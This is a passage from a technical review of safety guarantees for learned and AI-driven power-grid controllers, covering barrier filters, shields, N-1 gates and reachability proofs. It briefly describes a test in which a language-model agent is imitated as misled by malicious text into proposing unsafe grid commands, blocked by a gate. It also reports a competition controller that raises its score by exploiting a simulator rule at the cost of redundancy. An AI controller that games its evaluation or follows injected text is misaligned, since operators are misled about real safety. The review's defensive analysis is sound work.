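Yuan, Zhao and Cortés combined stability and safety guarantees in *Reinforcement learning for distributed transient frequency control with stability and safety guarantees* (2024). According to a summary by Kamal, Zhang and colleagues in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026), Yuan and colleagues first determine which control outputs are acceptable and then design a neural network whose output stays in that range. *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety* (2025) cites the 2024 paper alongside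 Zhang and Cortés's barrier controller.

In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) show how to do this for several inverters at once. They start from a robust controlled-invariant set, which is a set of grid states within the limits in which some controller can keep the grid under any disturbance from the disturbance class. They choose a polytope, a region with flat sides, as this set and compute it together with a simple linear controller that keeps the grid inside. At each time step, the allowed commands are those that keep the next state in the polytope under every such disturbance, and these commands also form a flat-sided set.

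The network doesn't output a command in gigawatts. It outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each inverter, and a formula stretches these numbers to fit the allowed set. The barrier condition can illustrate this for one battery. At 49.7 Hz after the 1 GW loss, a 1 GW battery with a = 0.5 may supply between 0.52 and 1 GW. Suppose the linear controller would supply 0.8 GW. Then

- 0 from the network gives 0.8 GW
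- −1 gives 0.52 GW
- −0.5 gives 0.66 GW
- 1 gives 1 GW

No choice of weights can produce a command outside the range. Computing the formula requires only finding the largest of a list of ratios, so the controller solves no optimisation problem while it runs. The formula is also differentiable, so the training program can calculate how each weight affects the final command. Least intervention no longer applies, because the network never issues a nominal command that could pass unchanged.

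Tabas and Zhang tested the design on a modified 9-bus system with three generators, three controllable inverter-based plants and three varying loads. The learned controller performed better on the control objective than the linear one, with the same guarantee. They also trained an ordinary network with a penalty for violating limits. It let rotor angles leave the permitted range early in training and later learned to keep them inside, but it violated the limits in testing. The network with the built-in guarantee had no violations in training or testing.

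The guarantee requires a linear grid model with bounded disturbances. Tabas and Zhang note that these disturbances can include model errors. But allowing for larger disturbances shrinks the invariant set, and eventually none exists. The controller also needs the angle and speed of every generator, which a large grid would have to collect centrally many times a second. Tabas and Zhang leave changes in the grid's layout and a decentralised version of the controller to future work.

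### Filtering during training

Other designers keep a barrier filter and include it in the training. *AdapSafe* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) does this for a model of the British grid in 2030 whose inertia, droop and power shortfall vary from case to case. The filter adds a correction to the network's command. It also changes the barrier parameter a with the risk, which is meant to make it cautious near the limit and reduce intervention elsewhere. The invariance proof allows this because it does not require a to be constant.

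Wan and colleagues correct the filter's model of the grid by estimating its error from recent data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty. The optimisation problem, as printed, uses the corrected model but adds no margin for the remaining uncertainty. It also penalises slack, the amount by which a requirement is missed, no more heavily than the filter's change to the command, so the filter may leave a requirement partly unmet even when power is available.

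The tests covered 50 randomly chosen cases, with a frequency limit of 0.8 Hz below nominal. *AdapSafe* had no violations, and its lowest frequency was 0.797 Hz below nominal. A simpler learned controller with a barrier filter had no violations in training but 12 in the tests. Without a filter, the two learned controllers had 22 and 57. These unfiltered controllers used much less control power than *AdapSafe*, and *AdapSafe* used less than half as much as the simpler filtered controller.

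A filter in the training loop can prevent the network from learning to avoid unsafe commands. If the filter corrects every unsafe command and the training program records only the corrected version, all commands appear to work well, and training does not discourage the unsafe ones. Wan and colleagues instead record the network's original command and reduce its reward in proportion to the correction.

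*Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Automatic Generation Control* (Mohamed, Nguyen and Kundur, 2025) applies barrier functions to the slower AGC layer. Its grid model has two areas, each with a thermal and a hydro plant. A learned controller sends new power references every two seconds, and a barrier check predicts each area's frequency half a second ahead. The frequency must stay within 0.4 Hz of nominal. During training, the check blocked commands that failed the barrier condition, ended that run and deducted 200 points. The penalty for an actual violation was 100,000 points, but none occurred. After a 5% change in load, the trained controller generally damped the response better than a conventional one and disturbed the power flow between the areas less.

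Every blocked command ended the training run, so the training record can't show whether the frequency would have stayed within its limit afterwards. Mohamed and colleagues tested this separately with a faulty command to one generator. The filter levelled the command off and kept both areas within 0.5 Hz of nominal, even when the load then changed by 2%. The prediction covers only a quarter of the time between commands, so a guarantee requires the filter to keep checking while a command is in force. The model is linear, and the team leaves nonlinear effects, deployment constraints and larger grids to later work.

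### Imitating an expert

Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs. Kamal and colleagues avoid them by training the network to copy an optimiser. For each sampled disturbance, the optimiser is given its size in advance and computes the smallest wind-turbine support that keeps the frequency within its limit. The network learns to reproduce these commands from the local frequency, the diesel generator's governor and engine, and the wind turbine's rotor speed. It isn't given the size of the disturbance, so it has to infer it from how the generator responds.

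A training constraint is meant to ensure stability. The output of each activation function, the nonlinear step inside a network, lies between two straight lines. The constraint requires a single quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases at every time step for any outputs between those lines. This turns the stability condition into a matrix inequality that standard software can check. Training alternates between copying the optimiser more closely and satisfying the inequality.

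The proof covers stability in a reduced linear model but not the frequency limit, although the paper's title refers to guaranteed performance. The optimiser uses as little support as possible, so its frequency curves barely stay within the limit. The network copies the optimiser with small errors, which pushed some of its curves slightly below the limit. Kamal and colleagues argue that these brief dips typically don't trigger load-shedding relays, and suggest training with a stricter limit.

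The stability proof has gaps too. Training stops when the network satisfies the inequality to within a tolerance, so a strict proof would require checking the final weights. The analysis also omits the network's constant (bias) terms and a deadband. Kamal and colleagues added the deadband because the trained network did not output exactly zero on an undisturbed grid.

They tested the controller in a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. With a limit of 59.5 Hz, a power imbalance of 0.75 MW lowered the frequency to about 59.35 Hz without the controller and about 59.5 Hz with it. Two such controllers at different buses also kept both generators within the limit without communicating with each other. An earlier experiment on the reduced model supports using the stability constraint. A linear controller trained without it kept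 the first dip within the limit, but the frequency then began to diverge.

### Lower average risk without a proof

Some methods aim to make learned controllers less likely to violate limits, without ruling violations out. *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller to maximise reward while keeping the expected penalty for violations below a set threshold. During training, it disturbs the state at ten levels of severity and combines the results pessimistically. The method doesn't need equations for the system, which helps where no good model exists.

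Wan, Yang and colleagues tested *Fuz-RL* on simulated cart-pole, drone and point-robot tasks, not on a grid. Adding it to one standard method reduced the share of violations from 48% to 28% in a drone-tracking task with noisy observations, but raised it from 35% to 38% in a cart-pole tracking task. They prove that their problem is equivalent to one that limits expected cost under the worst dynamics in a given range. Expected cost is an average, so it can be low even if a few runs go badly wrong.

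### Proved barriers and sampled barriers

A paper can claim a barrier guarantee without proving that the condition holds at every state. In the one-machine example, the algebra proves this. But when a designer learns the barrier function or the grid model from data, a low training error shows only that the condition holds, or nearly holds, at the sampled states.

Checking the barrier condition at sampled frequencies, however many, can't support a guarantee without a bound on how fast the margin by which it holds changes between samples. Suppose the samples are 0.01 Hz apart and the margin changes by at most 5 Hz per second for each hertz. If the condition holds at every sample, it can fail by at most 0.025 Hz per second between them. With a = 0.5, the δ/a formula from the previous section then gives a guarantee with a slightly wider limit, because h can't fall more than 0.05 below zero.

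The number of samples also grows quickly with the size of the grid. Sampling two state variables at 100 values each requires 10,000 samples. A grid with 10 generators, each with an angle and a speed, has 20 state variables and requires 10^40 samples. Methods that check whole regions at once avoid sampling every combination, as a later section explains.

*AdapSafe* uses a known barrier function but learns the correction to its model, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that correction is. Wan and colleagues found no violations in 50 test cases, which is useful evidence about the cases they sampled from. But if 6% of such cases led to a violation, a run of 50 tests would still have no violations about one time in twenty. A grid operator would need a far lower failure rate than that for large losses of supply.

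### Where to put the guarantee

Networks and grids both change over time. The table shows what each design has to redo to keep its guarantee.

| Design | What it guarantees in the model | After retraining the network | After a change in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone network | Stability | Nothing, if all slopes stay at zero or above | Nothing, if a steady point still exists |
| Output fitted to an invariant set | Limits hold for all disturbances in the class | Nothing | Recompute the set |
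| Barrier filter with a known model | Limits hold if the filter has enough power | Nothing | Update the model |
| Barrier filter with a learned model | Limits hold only if the learning error has a known bound | Nothing, if the learned model stays the same | Establish a new error bound |
| Imitation with a stability constraint | Stability, once the final weights pass the check | Check the new weights | Check again with the new model |
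| Training for low average risk | No limit on a single run | Repeat the tests | Repeat the tests |

A filter used only in operation is easiest to combine with other suppliers' software, because the network's supplier doesn't have to know about it. But a network trained without the filter may keep issuing commands that the filter rejects. The grid then spends more time near its limits, and the network may perform worse than it did in training. Training with the filter avoids much of this, but the filter must stay in place during operation because the network alone has no guarantee.

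Building the guarantee into the network removes the separate filter, so if a programming error allows one slope to become negative, nothing downstream catches it. Anyone can at least check a finished monotone network by adding up its weights.

The two approaches can also work together. In the one-machine example without turbines, the filter supplies the larger of the network's command and the minimum that the barrier condition requires. After a fixed loss, both increase as the frequency falls, so the filtered response is still monotone and the grid has both the stability proof and the frequency limit. Once turbines respond, the minimum also depends on their output, so this argument no longer proves stability.

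## Filtering switching and dispatch commands

A battery's output varies continuously, so a filter can respond to an unsafe command by searching for a slightly different one that is safe. But a line is either open or closed, so when opening it is unsafe, the filter has no intermediate command to try.

Splitting a substation is also an all-or-nothing choice. An operator divides its lines, generators and loads between two busbars, the conductors that join them together, and each element connects to one or the other. Ten elements allow 512 arrangements, and two substations of that size allow about 262,000. Moving one line to the other busbar is the smallest possible change to such a command, but it can redirect hundreds of megawatts because power divides among all available paths. The effect on any one line therefore depends on the whole network.

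Redispatch, which changes the output of plants, is closer to the continuous case. As long as no line opens or closes, the flows respond almost linearly to these changes. If moving one megawatt of production from plant A to plant B takes 0.3 MW off an overloaded line, relieving the line by 60 MW requires moving 200 MW. A quadratic program can choose such changes for many plants at once. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its entry to a competition in running a simulated grid. But every switching action changes the factor of 0.3, and starting or stopping a plant is again a yes-or-no decision.

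### Testing a command on a model first

Since no formula gives the nearest safe switching command, the usual gate tests the proposed command on a model of the grid:

1. The gate receives the command in a fixed format, such as "open line 12", and applies it to a copy of the grid's present state.
2. It runs a power flow, a calculation of the voltages and line flows at which the network settles, and compares the results with the limits.
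3. It removes one component, such as a line or a generator, and runs the power flow again. It does this for every component in turn. The N-1 rule requires the limits to hold in all these cases, with N standing for the number of components in service.
4. If every case passes, the gate permits the command. Otherwise it substitutes an alternative that passes, or refuses.

Suppose a 1 GW plant feeds the 30 GW example grid through three identical lines, each rated at 600 MW. Each line carries 333 MW, and would carry 500 MW if one of the others failed. An AI controller issues a command to open one line to relieve an overload elsewhere. The command passes the first power flow check, with 500 MW on each remaining line. But if one of those two failed, the last line would carry 1,000 MW. Its protection would disconnect it, and the grid would lose the plant's full 1 GW, as in the frequency examples.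 The gate therefore rejects the command. If redispatch first lowers the plant's output to 600 MW, the same command passes.

The N-1 rule makes the check much slower. The competition network has 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators, so testing one command against the loss of any line or generator takes 249 power flows, including the one for the intact network. Searching 500 candidate commands takes 124,500 power flows, or about 21 minutes at an assumed 10 milliseconds per power flow, while the competition runs in five-minute steps. Covering the loss of any two lines would add 17,205 power flows for each candidate.

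Engineers use line outage distribution factors to predict flows quickly after a line is lost. Each factor is the share of the lost line's flow that moves to a particular other line. In the example, the factor is 1 with two lines and 0.5 with three, so with three lines the flow after a loss is 333 + 0.5 × 333, or 500 MW. Once the factors for a network layout are known, predicting a flow takes one multiplication and one addition. Krame Kadurha and colleagues use such predictions to shortlist up to three line openings and to plan redispatch ahead of scheduled outages. Because the predictions ignore voltage and losses, their controller then simulates the resulting commands in full. The controller made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. It is this fast partly because it does not apply the full N-1 rule and instead assumes, when simulating candidate commands,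 that no unannounced outage occurs.

More computers also help. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) describes a language-model system that runs many such cases in parallel on a cluster.

### Between two acceptable states

A power flow describes the state in which the grid settles, but not how the grid gets there or whether it does. The plant from the example, now at 600 MW with two lines in service, illustrates this limit. If one line fails, the other carries 600 MW, exactly its rating, so the N-1 check passes.

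Suppose the lines are long, so that each can transmit at most 660 MW. The power a line transmits equals 660 MW times the sine of the angle between the plant's rotor and the machines at the other end. The angle is 27 degrees with two lines and has to be 65 degrees with one. While the rotor moves from the first angle to the second, the turbine supplies more power than the line takes away, so the rotor speeds up and overshoots 65 degrees. Beyond 115 degrees the line again transmits less than the turbine supplies, which accelerates the rotor further, and the plant falls out of step with the grid.

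In the simplest model, with no damping and a very large grid at the far end, the plant stays synchronized with the grid only if it produces less than about 560 MW. If a short circuit causes the line to disconnect, the limit is lower, because the plant can deliver little power until the fault clears. A gate that checks only power flows would permit 600 MW. Finding the lower limit requires simulating the rotor's motion in small time steps for each possible loss, which takes much longer than a power-flow calculation.

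### Commands that lead to a dead end

Another weakness of the usual gate is that it checks each command separately, so it can let through a command that is safe now but leaves no safe command later. This can happen because switching equipment often has to wait between operations, and power plants can change their output only at a limited rate. In the competition, a line that has just opened or closed can't switch again for three steps.

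Suppose a city imports 575 MW through three lines like those above. The N-1 rule allows it to import 1,200 MW with all three in service and 600 MW with one open. Demand rises by 10 MW every five minutes. The city's own plant can raise or lower its output by 5 MW in that time, and a line that opens must stay open for 15 minutes. The gate checks the import five minutes ahead.

| Time | Command | Import five minutes later | Check |
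|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open one line | 585 MW | Passes |
| 5 minutes | Lower the city's plant by 5 MW | 600 MW | Passes |
| 10 minutes | Raise the plant by 5 MW, the most it can | 605 MW | Fails |

At ten minutes, every available command fails, and so does doing nothing. The mistake was changing the plant's output at five minutes, not opening the line. If the plant had held its output at that point and raised it at ten minutes, the import would have peaked at 600 MW and the line could then have been closed again.

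A shield in the formal sense prevents this. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield by solving a game between the controller, which chooses commands, and the environment, which chooses any event the model allows. The calculation starts with all states that satisfy the limits. It repeatedly deletes every state from which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set, whatever the controller does, until no such states are left. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield permits a command only if the next state is certain to lie in that region, which makes the region a discrete counterpart of a forward-invariant set.

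For the city, the calculation works backwards from the moment the line can close. The import can be at most 595 MW at ten minutes, 590 MW at five minutes and 585 MW when the line opens. The shield therefore allows the line to open with the import at 575 MW, but blocks the cut in the plant's output because it would raise the import to 600 MW at ten minutes.

Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a water tank. Its valve admits up to 2 litres a second and must keep each setting for three seconds, and the level must stay below 100 litres. A one-step check would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, but the shield forbids opening it above 93.

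They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, since it blocks a command only if a later violation is possible under the model. To restrict the controller less, they suggest having it submit a ranked list of commands, from which the shield takes the first safe one. This also suits switching commands, which have no nearest safe alternative.

The proof holds only while the real system behaves as the model allows, and the model has to be small enough for the calculation. The model of the city needs only two variables, its import and the time until the line can close, and the tank's game has 602 states. In the competition network, the 186 lines alone can be open or closed in about 10^56 combinations. A shield for a real grid would therefore need a simplified model that still includes everything that affects safety.

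Simulating further ahead is easier, but it finds only dead ends within the chosen horizon. The controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues normally simulates two steps and, when a line is already overloaded, up to eight. It completed 706 of 764 test runs with the longer check and 688 without it. Some of its failures were dead ends that line loadings don't show. In runs that ended because no feasible redispatch existed, peak line loading was no higher than in completed runs, but the plants together could lower their output by a median of only 79 MW at the end, compared with 151 MW in completed runs.

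### Shielding on Grid2Op

Researchers usually test switching controllers on Grid2Op, a simulation platform in which a controller must keep a network running through changes in demand, outages and overloads. The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions are built on it. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) describes how the leading entries moved from learning by trial and error alone to methods that also search through simulated sequences of actions.

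Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, used Grid2Op to compare a single learned policy with a two-level design, with and without a shield. He trained the agents on a 14-bus network, tested some of them on that network with a line forced out of service, and then moved them to a larger network without retraining. Each run lasted at most 200 steps. A loading of 1 means that a line is at its limit.

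| Agent | Steps survived, 14 buses with outage | Average peak loading, 14 buses with outage | Average peak loading, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| Shield without the two-level design | 158 | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| Two-level design without shield | not reported | not reported | 0.98 |
| Two-level design with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The paper calls safety a runtime invariant but doesn't prove that the invariant holds. The shield simulates one step and vetoes an action if it predicts a loading above 0.98. According to the appendix, it then substitutes "do nothing" without checking whether that is safe. The only other actions open a single line, so the agent can't redispatch plants or close a line again. These limits explain how the shielded single policy could average a peak loading of 1.14, since a forced outage can overload a line by itself and vetoing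 an action doesn't relieve the overload.

The large-network results give little support for the shield. All four agents survived to the end, and the unshielded single policy had almost the same peak loading as the full design, whose shield vetoed about 12 actions per run. The appendix also describes the lower level of the two-level design as the shield itself, so it is unclear what the design consists of when the shield is off. The preprint gives the large network 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines.

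Competition scores need similar care. The controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios in the final test of the 2026 contest, partly because of a contest rule. The simulator cancels an attack on a region if one of that region's attackable lines is already out of service, so the controller deliberately keeps one such line open in each region. When the team switched this off, attacks across their 764 runs rose from 62 to 2,378, and completed runs fell from 706 to 679. The command that opens these lines bypasses the simulation check. The team acknowledges that an attacker free to choose another target could exploit the lost redundancy.

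### When the model's probabilities are uncertain

The shield described by Alshiekh and colleagues treats every event in its model as possible, however unlikely. On a grid this could block almost every command, because some combination of failures can always break the limits. A shield could instead limit the probability of a violation, but the probabilities of events are rarely known exactly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives each probability a range and assumes the worst value in it.

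The shield keeps a risk budget, which is the highest probability of a violation it may still accept. It permits a choice only if the expected risk afterwards, under worst-case probabilities, stays within the budget. Suppose the budget for a day is 1%. Opening one line makes the grid depend on a second, and a violation follows if the second line fails before the first is closed again. If the second line does not fail, the risk over the rest of the day is 0.5% even with the best decisions.

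In 1,000 trials, the second line never failed. The standard 95% confidence interval for its failure probability runs from zero to 0.37%. At the upper limit, the total risk is 0.37% plus 0.5% of the remaining 99.63%, or about 0.87%, so the shield permits the command. After only 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 3.6% and the total risk is 4.1%, so the shield blocks it. A shield that relied on the observed frequency of zero would permit the command in both cases.

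Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows meets the safety requirement for all probabilities in the ranges. Under further technical conditions, the shield also allows every policy that does so. When the ranges come from samples, the guarantee has the same confidence level as the ranges. In tests on media streaming and two games, these shields met the required probability, while shields based on observed frequencies often missed it with small or moderate samples. In one game, too few samples made the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

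None of the tests involved a grid, where the data would be hard to get. The method needs samples for every state-action combination in its model, and all the ranges have to hold at once, so a larger model needs more samples for each combination. Grid failures are also rare. A simulator can supply millions of trials, but those trials measure the failure rates its designers put in.

### Commands from language models

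Language-model agents can turn alarms, documents and an operator's request into a grid command, but a correctly written command can still overload a line. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) places a gate between such an agent and the equipment. The agent may only change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a limited amount of demand or do nothing. The gate runs a simplified power flow for each command and checks that the network stays connected and within its limits. If a check fails, the gate blocks the command and refers it to a person or a separately certified controller.

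To imitate an agent misled by malicious text, Rafy used a random source that proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. Checking only the format let all 421 through. A filter that looked for suspicious wording let through 210, and the gate none. This confirms that the software follows its own rule, because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe. The errors appeared once the model was wrong:

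| Error in the model | Unsafe commands released, 5% error | Unsafe commands released, 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| Demand at each bus wrong by up to this much | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| Every line's real rating lower by this much | 10.2% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand partly cancel out, but errors in ratings do not if every rating is too high. As with the frequency limits, a designer who knows the largest possible error can lower every rating in the model by that amount.

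The median check took 0.18 milliseconds on a 14-bus network, but the gate tests each command only with every other component in service. Also testing each command against the loss of each of the network's 20 lines and transformers and five generators would raise the time to only about 5 milliseconds. Rafy also lists voltage, dynamics, cascading failures and sequences of commands among the study's omissions.

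Other systems use the power flow to improve the agent's plan as well as to check it. In *Grid-Agent* by Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), a language model plans switching, battery use and demand cuts, and the software tests the plan on a copy of the network. If the plan doesn't improve the situation, the software restores the copy and the model tries again. Four of the six language models tested resolved every scenario on networks of up to 69 buses. The two smallest models resolved 63% and 44% of them. Average times ranged from under 6 seconds to more than 16, which is far too slow for frequency control but fast enough for many dispatch decisions. The paper describes no N-1 check and presents the system as exploratory.

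Carrying out a plan can take the grid through bad states even if the plan works in simulation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses a problem, acts on a simulated network and re-runs the power flow until no violation remains. In one run, the agent disconnects a line, finds the voltage too high at two buses and then lowers the generators' settings. On a real grid, those buses would stay above their limit until the generators responded. The gate therefore has to check the state after every command in a plan, and may have to reverse the order of the commands.

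Some designs leave final approval to a person. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) requires every number shown to a control-room operator to come from a conventional calculation, and lets the language model propose actions but not authorise them. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses a language model earlier, to revise the switching actions that another agent learns from. This may produce a better policy, but it does not check commands before they are executed.

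A gate also fails if it shares the agent's false information. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews several of these systems and finds that none of the studies tested the case where the gate and the agent use the same wrong data. In the example with the 600 MW plant, suppose one of the three lines is already out of service but the control centre's data show it as closed. The agent proposes to open another. The gate calculates that two lines will remain and permits the command, but only one will remain, and if it fails the plant is disconnected. Measured flows could reveal the error beforehand, because the model predicts 200 MW on each of three lines while the meters would read 300, 300 and zero.

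## Proving the filtered system safe before it runs

The proof behind a command filter assumes that, in every state the grid reaches, some available command satisfies the barrier condition and the equations used to derive that condition still apply. For one machine and one battery, a few lines of algebra are enough to verify both assumptions. A model with ten generators, their controls and all the bus voltages is too complicated for that, so engineers compute in advance which states the model can reach and check the limits there.

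### Simulation and enclosure

A simulation follows one trajectory from one starting state under one disturbance. Althoff (2022), in *Benchmarks for the Formal Verification of Power Systems*, notes that engineers still check most power systems this way, although they rarely know the starting state exactly, wind and demand fluctuate, and equipment changes with age. Simulating the extreme starting states can't prove safety either. With 18 uncertain starting values, each at its highest or lowest, there are 262,144 such states, and simulating them all may still miss the worst trajectory, because grid equations are nonlinear and the worst starting state can lie between the extremes.

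The worst starting state is hard to guess even in a small model. In the 30 GW example, with H = 4 s and a turbine lag of 2 s, the system loses 1 GW. If its frequency is 0.05 Hz higher at the moment of the loss, then five seconds later it is 0.013 Hz lower than it would otherwise have been, because the turbines open their valves less at first.

Reachability analysis computes an enclosure, a region that contains every trajectory the model allows from a given set of starting states under a given class of disturbances. If the enclosure never touches the unsafe region, none of those trajectories does.

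### Moving a set forward in time

The state of the example grid consists of its frequency deviation and the turbines' response. Suppose that when the 1 GW loss occurs, the frequency is anywhere within 0.05 Hz of nominal and the turbine output anywhere within 0.1 GW of its schedule. These starting states form a rectangle. Reachability software usually describes such a region as a zonotope:

x = c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₚgₚ, with every β between −1 and 1

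Here c is the centre, and the vectors g are called generators, in a sense unrelated to power plants. The rectangle has its centre at (0 Hz, 0 GW) and generators (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.1).

In a linear model, moving the set forward by one second means multiplying the centre and each generator by the same matrix, then shifting the centre to account for the loss. The result is

- centre (−0.196 Hz, 0.172 GW)
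- first generator (0.041, −0.073)
- second generator (0.015, 0.046)

The absolute values of the generators' first entries add up to 0.057 Hz, the spread in frequency on each side of the center. After one second, the frequency is therefore between 49.75 and 49.86 Hz.

The rectangle has become a slanted parallelogram because, as the first generator shows, a grid that started at a higher frequency now has less turbine power. A program that drew a new upright box around the set after every second would lose this connection and include combinations of low frequency and low turbine power that cannot occur. After ten seconds, the box's frequency range would be ±0.20 Hz around the centre, while the true range is ±0.004 Hz.

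The set also has to cover the time between steps. The program takes the convex hull of the old and new sets, the smallest region without dents that contains both. It then enlarges this region, because trajectories curve and can leave it. Halfway through the first second, for example, the frequency at the centre of the set is 0.005 Hz below the straight line between its two end values. If demand may also fluctuate by 50 MW either way, the program adds generator vectors to the set, which widen its frequency range by another 0.01 Hz on each side after one second.

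Zonotopes suit this work because multiplying one by a matrix, or adding two together, gives another zonotope. *Compositional Transient Stability Analysis of Power Systems* (El-Guindy, Chen and Althoff, 2017) compares them with general polytopes, which can need exponentially more data as the number of variables grows, and with ellipsoids, whose sum is usually not an ellipsoid. But each addition lengthens the zonotope's list of generator vectors, so the program regularly replaces many short vectors with a few that enclose them, which makes the set slightly larger.

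Finally, the program compares the enclosure with the limits. Without fluctuating demand, the lowest frequency in the example's set is 49.59 Hz, reached after about three seconds. The frequency therefore stays above a 49.5 Hz limit from every starting state in the rectangle.

### Why a failed proof does not mean danger

The program that draws a new box each second also keeps its box above 49.5 Hz past the three-second mark. At 12 seconds, however, the box extends below 49.5 Hz, although every real trajectory has almost settled at 49.75 Hz. The program would have to report that it could not prove the limit, because its box encloses the trajectories too loosely.

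No algorithm can compute the exact reachable set for nonlinear grid equations in general, so every tool computes a larger set that contains it. If this larger set stays within the limit, the model is proven safe, but if it crosses the limit, the model may still be safe because the exact set may not cross it. After a failed proof, the engineer can retry with shorter time steps, divide the starting set into smaller pieces, or look for a simulation that crosses the limit, which is the only one of these that can show the model is unsafe.

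### Errors that feed on themselves

Real grid equations are nonlinear. For example, one of the long lines in the switching example transmits 660 MW times the sine of the angle across it. At each time step, reachability software replaces this curve with a straight line and adds a bound on the resulting error to the disturbances. The bound is about 2 MW if the angle is known to be within 6 degrees of 27 degrees, and about 45 MW if it is known only to within 24 degrees.

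The bound grows roughly with the square of the set's width, and a larger bound makes the next set wider. In a well-controlled grid, trajectories converge fast enough to limit this growth, but near instability the computed set can grow without limit.

The program also needs the error to compute the reachable set, and the set to compute the error. Althoff (2014), in *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems using Reachable Sets*, resolves this circular dependency by guessing the error first. The program takes the error from the previous step, enlarges it, and uses this guess to compute the set. It then checks whether the resulting error fits inside the guess. If it doesn't, the program tries a larger guess. If the error exceeds a limit chosen by the user, the program splits the set or shortens the step.

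This check took about 90% of the computing time. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of variables, so doubling the variables makes it take about 32 times as long. The running time of the other operations grows with the third power.

### What earlier grid proofs achieved

Althoff applied the method to standard test networks with 14 and 30 buses, using equations that include the bus voltages. In each case, the largest plant disconnected from the grid for 0.03 seconds and then reconnected. The calculation continued until every trajectory had returned to the starting set, after 4.0 and 4.4 seconds of grid time. An earlier paper, *Transient Stability Analysis by Reachable Set Computation* by Althoff, Cvetković and Ilić, verified a response of the 14-bus network.

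The fastest proof for the 30-bus network took 24 minutes. Simulating all 262,144 combinations of extreme starting values for its 18 dynamic variables, at 1.5 seconds each, would have taken about four and a half days and would not have checked the states in between.

Dividing the network made the calculation faster, but when Althoff computed the reachable sets of two halves of the 14-bus network separately, the enclosure exploded after 0.27 seconds. The calculation for each half had to allow for any voltage and angle within a given range at its border, including combinations that excite oscillations but that the other half would never produce. Althoff avoided this by keeping one set for the whole network and dividing only the error calculation, which barely changed the size of the enclosure.

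El-Guindy and colleagues later computed each machine's set separately. They bounded the voltages and angles at each machine's bus, computed all the sets in parallel, and checked the bounds against the network equations after each step. For three machines and nine buses, the computation took 51 seconds instead of 20 minutes. Their machine model has only two state variables and keeps turbine power constant, so it suits the first seconds after a fault better than a full frequency dip.

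In another of Althoff's cases, the failed proof reflected a real problem. A simulation from the centre of the starting set gave 0.323 seconds as the longest tolerable outage of the plant. With an outage of that length, the enclosure grew without bound after the plant reconnected. Simulations from other points in the set showed that some trajectories did settle at a different operating point. He recommends shortening the outage until the proof succeeds.

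None of these proofs includes a command filter.

### A filter tested online

Albustami and colleagues added a barrier filter to detailed grid models and then tried to certify the filtered system. They used the four-generator Kundur two-area test system and the ten-generator 39-bus system. The filter adjusts the voltage target of each generator's exciter (its voltage control) and the power setting of its governor. Conventional controls, not AI, supplied the nominal behaviour, although the method accepts a learned policy.

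These settings enter the network equations directly, so the barrier condition would contain both the command and its rate of change. To avoid this, the team places a short lag of 0.02 or 0.05 seconds between the filter and the equipment. The lag raises the relative degree by one, to three for frequency and to four or five for voltage.

The permitted ranges were ±0.5 Hz and ±0.05 per unit. The paper reports its results as barrier values, which the table converts into the largest deviation from nominal, assuming a nominal frequency of 60 Hz.

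| Network and disturbance | Limit supervised | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-area, 5% load ramp | Voltage | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| Two-area, 5% load ramp | Voltage and frequency | 0.095 (voltage) | 0.034 (voltage) |
| Two-area, generator trip | Frequency | 0.66 Hz | 0.62 Hz |
| 39-bus, 15% load ramp | Voltage | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 39-bus, 20% load ramp | Voltage | Collapse after 2.6 s | 0.09, no collapse |

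In the combined two-area case, the filter kept all eight supervised quantities within their limits. It used slack to do this, so the invariance theorem doesn't cover this run. After the generator trip, the filter reduced the violation slightly but could not prevent it, because the governors had too little adjustable power.

The most striking result is that the filter prevented a collapse during the 20% ramp. Without the filter, the simulation broke down as voltages fell. With it, the grid kept running for the full 3.8 seconds, though at least one voltage left the permitted band. The filter appears to have reached its limit on every voltage setting in the two 39-bus ramps, since the largest command reported, 0.316, matches the length of a vector of ten voltage settings that are all at their limit of 0.10.

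Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The two load-ramp runs on the two-area system supposedly used the same ramp, but without the filter, the voltage stayed within the band in one run and left it in the other. In a generator trip on the 39-bus system, the filter issued no command, yet the lowest barrier value still differs between the runs with and without it. The comparisons are therefore better evidence of what the filter can do than of how much it improves the response.

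The voltage results also cover only generator buses. Other buses have no local voltage control in this design, so the filter doesn't supervise them. The filter usually finished well within its 20-millisecond step, but its slowest update took 87 milliseconds, almost all of it spent recomputing the coefficients of the barrier conditions.

### From the filter to a certificate

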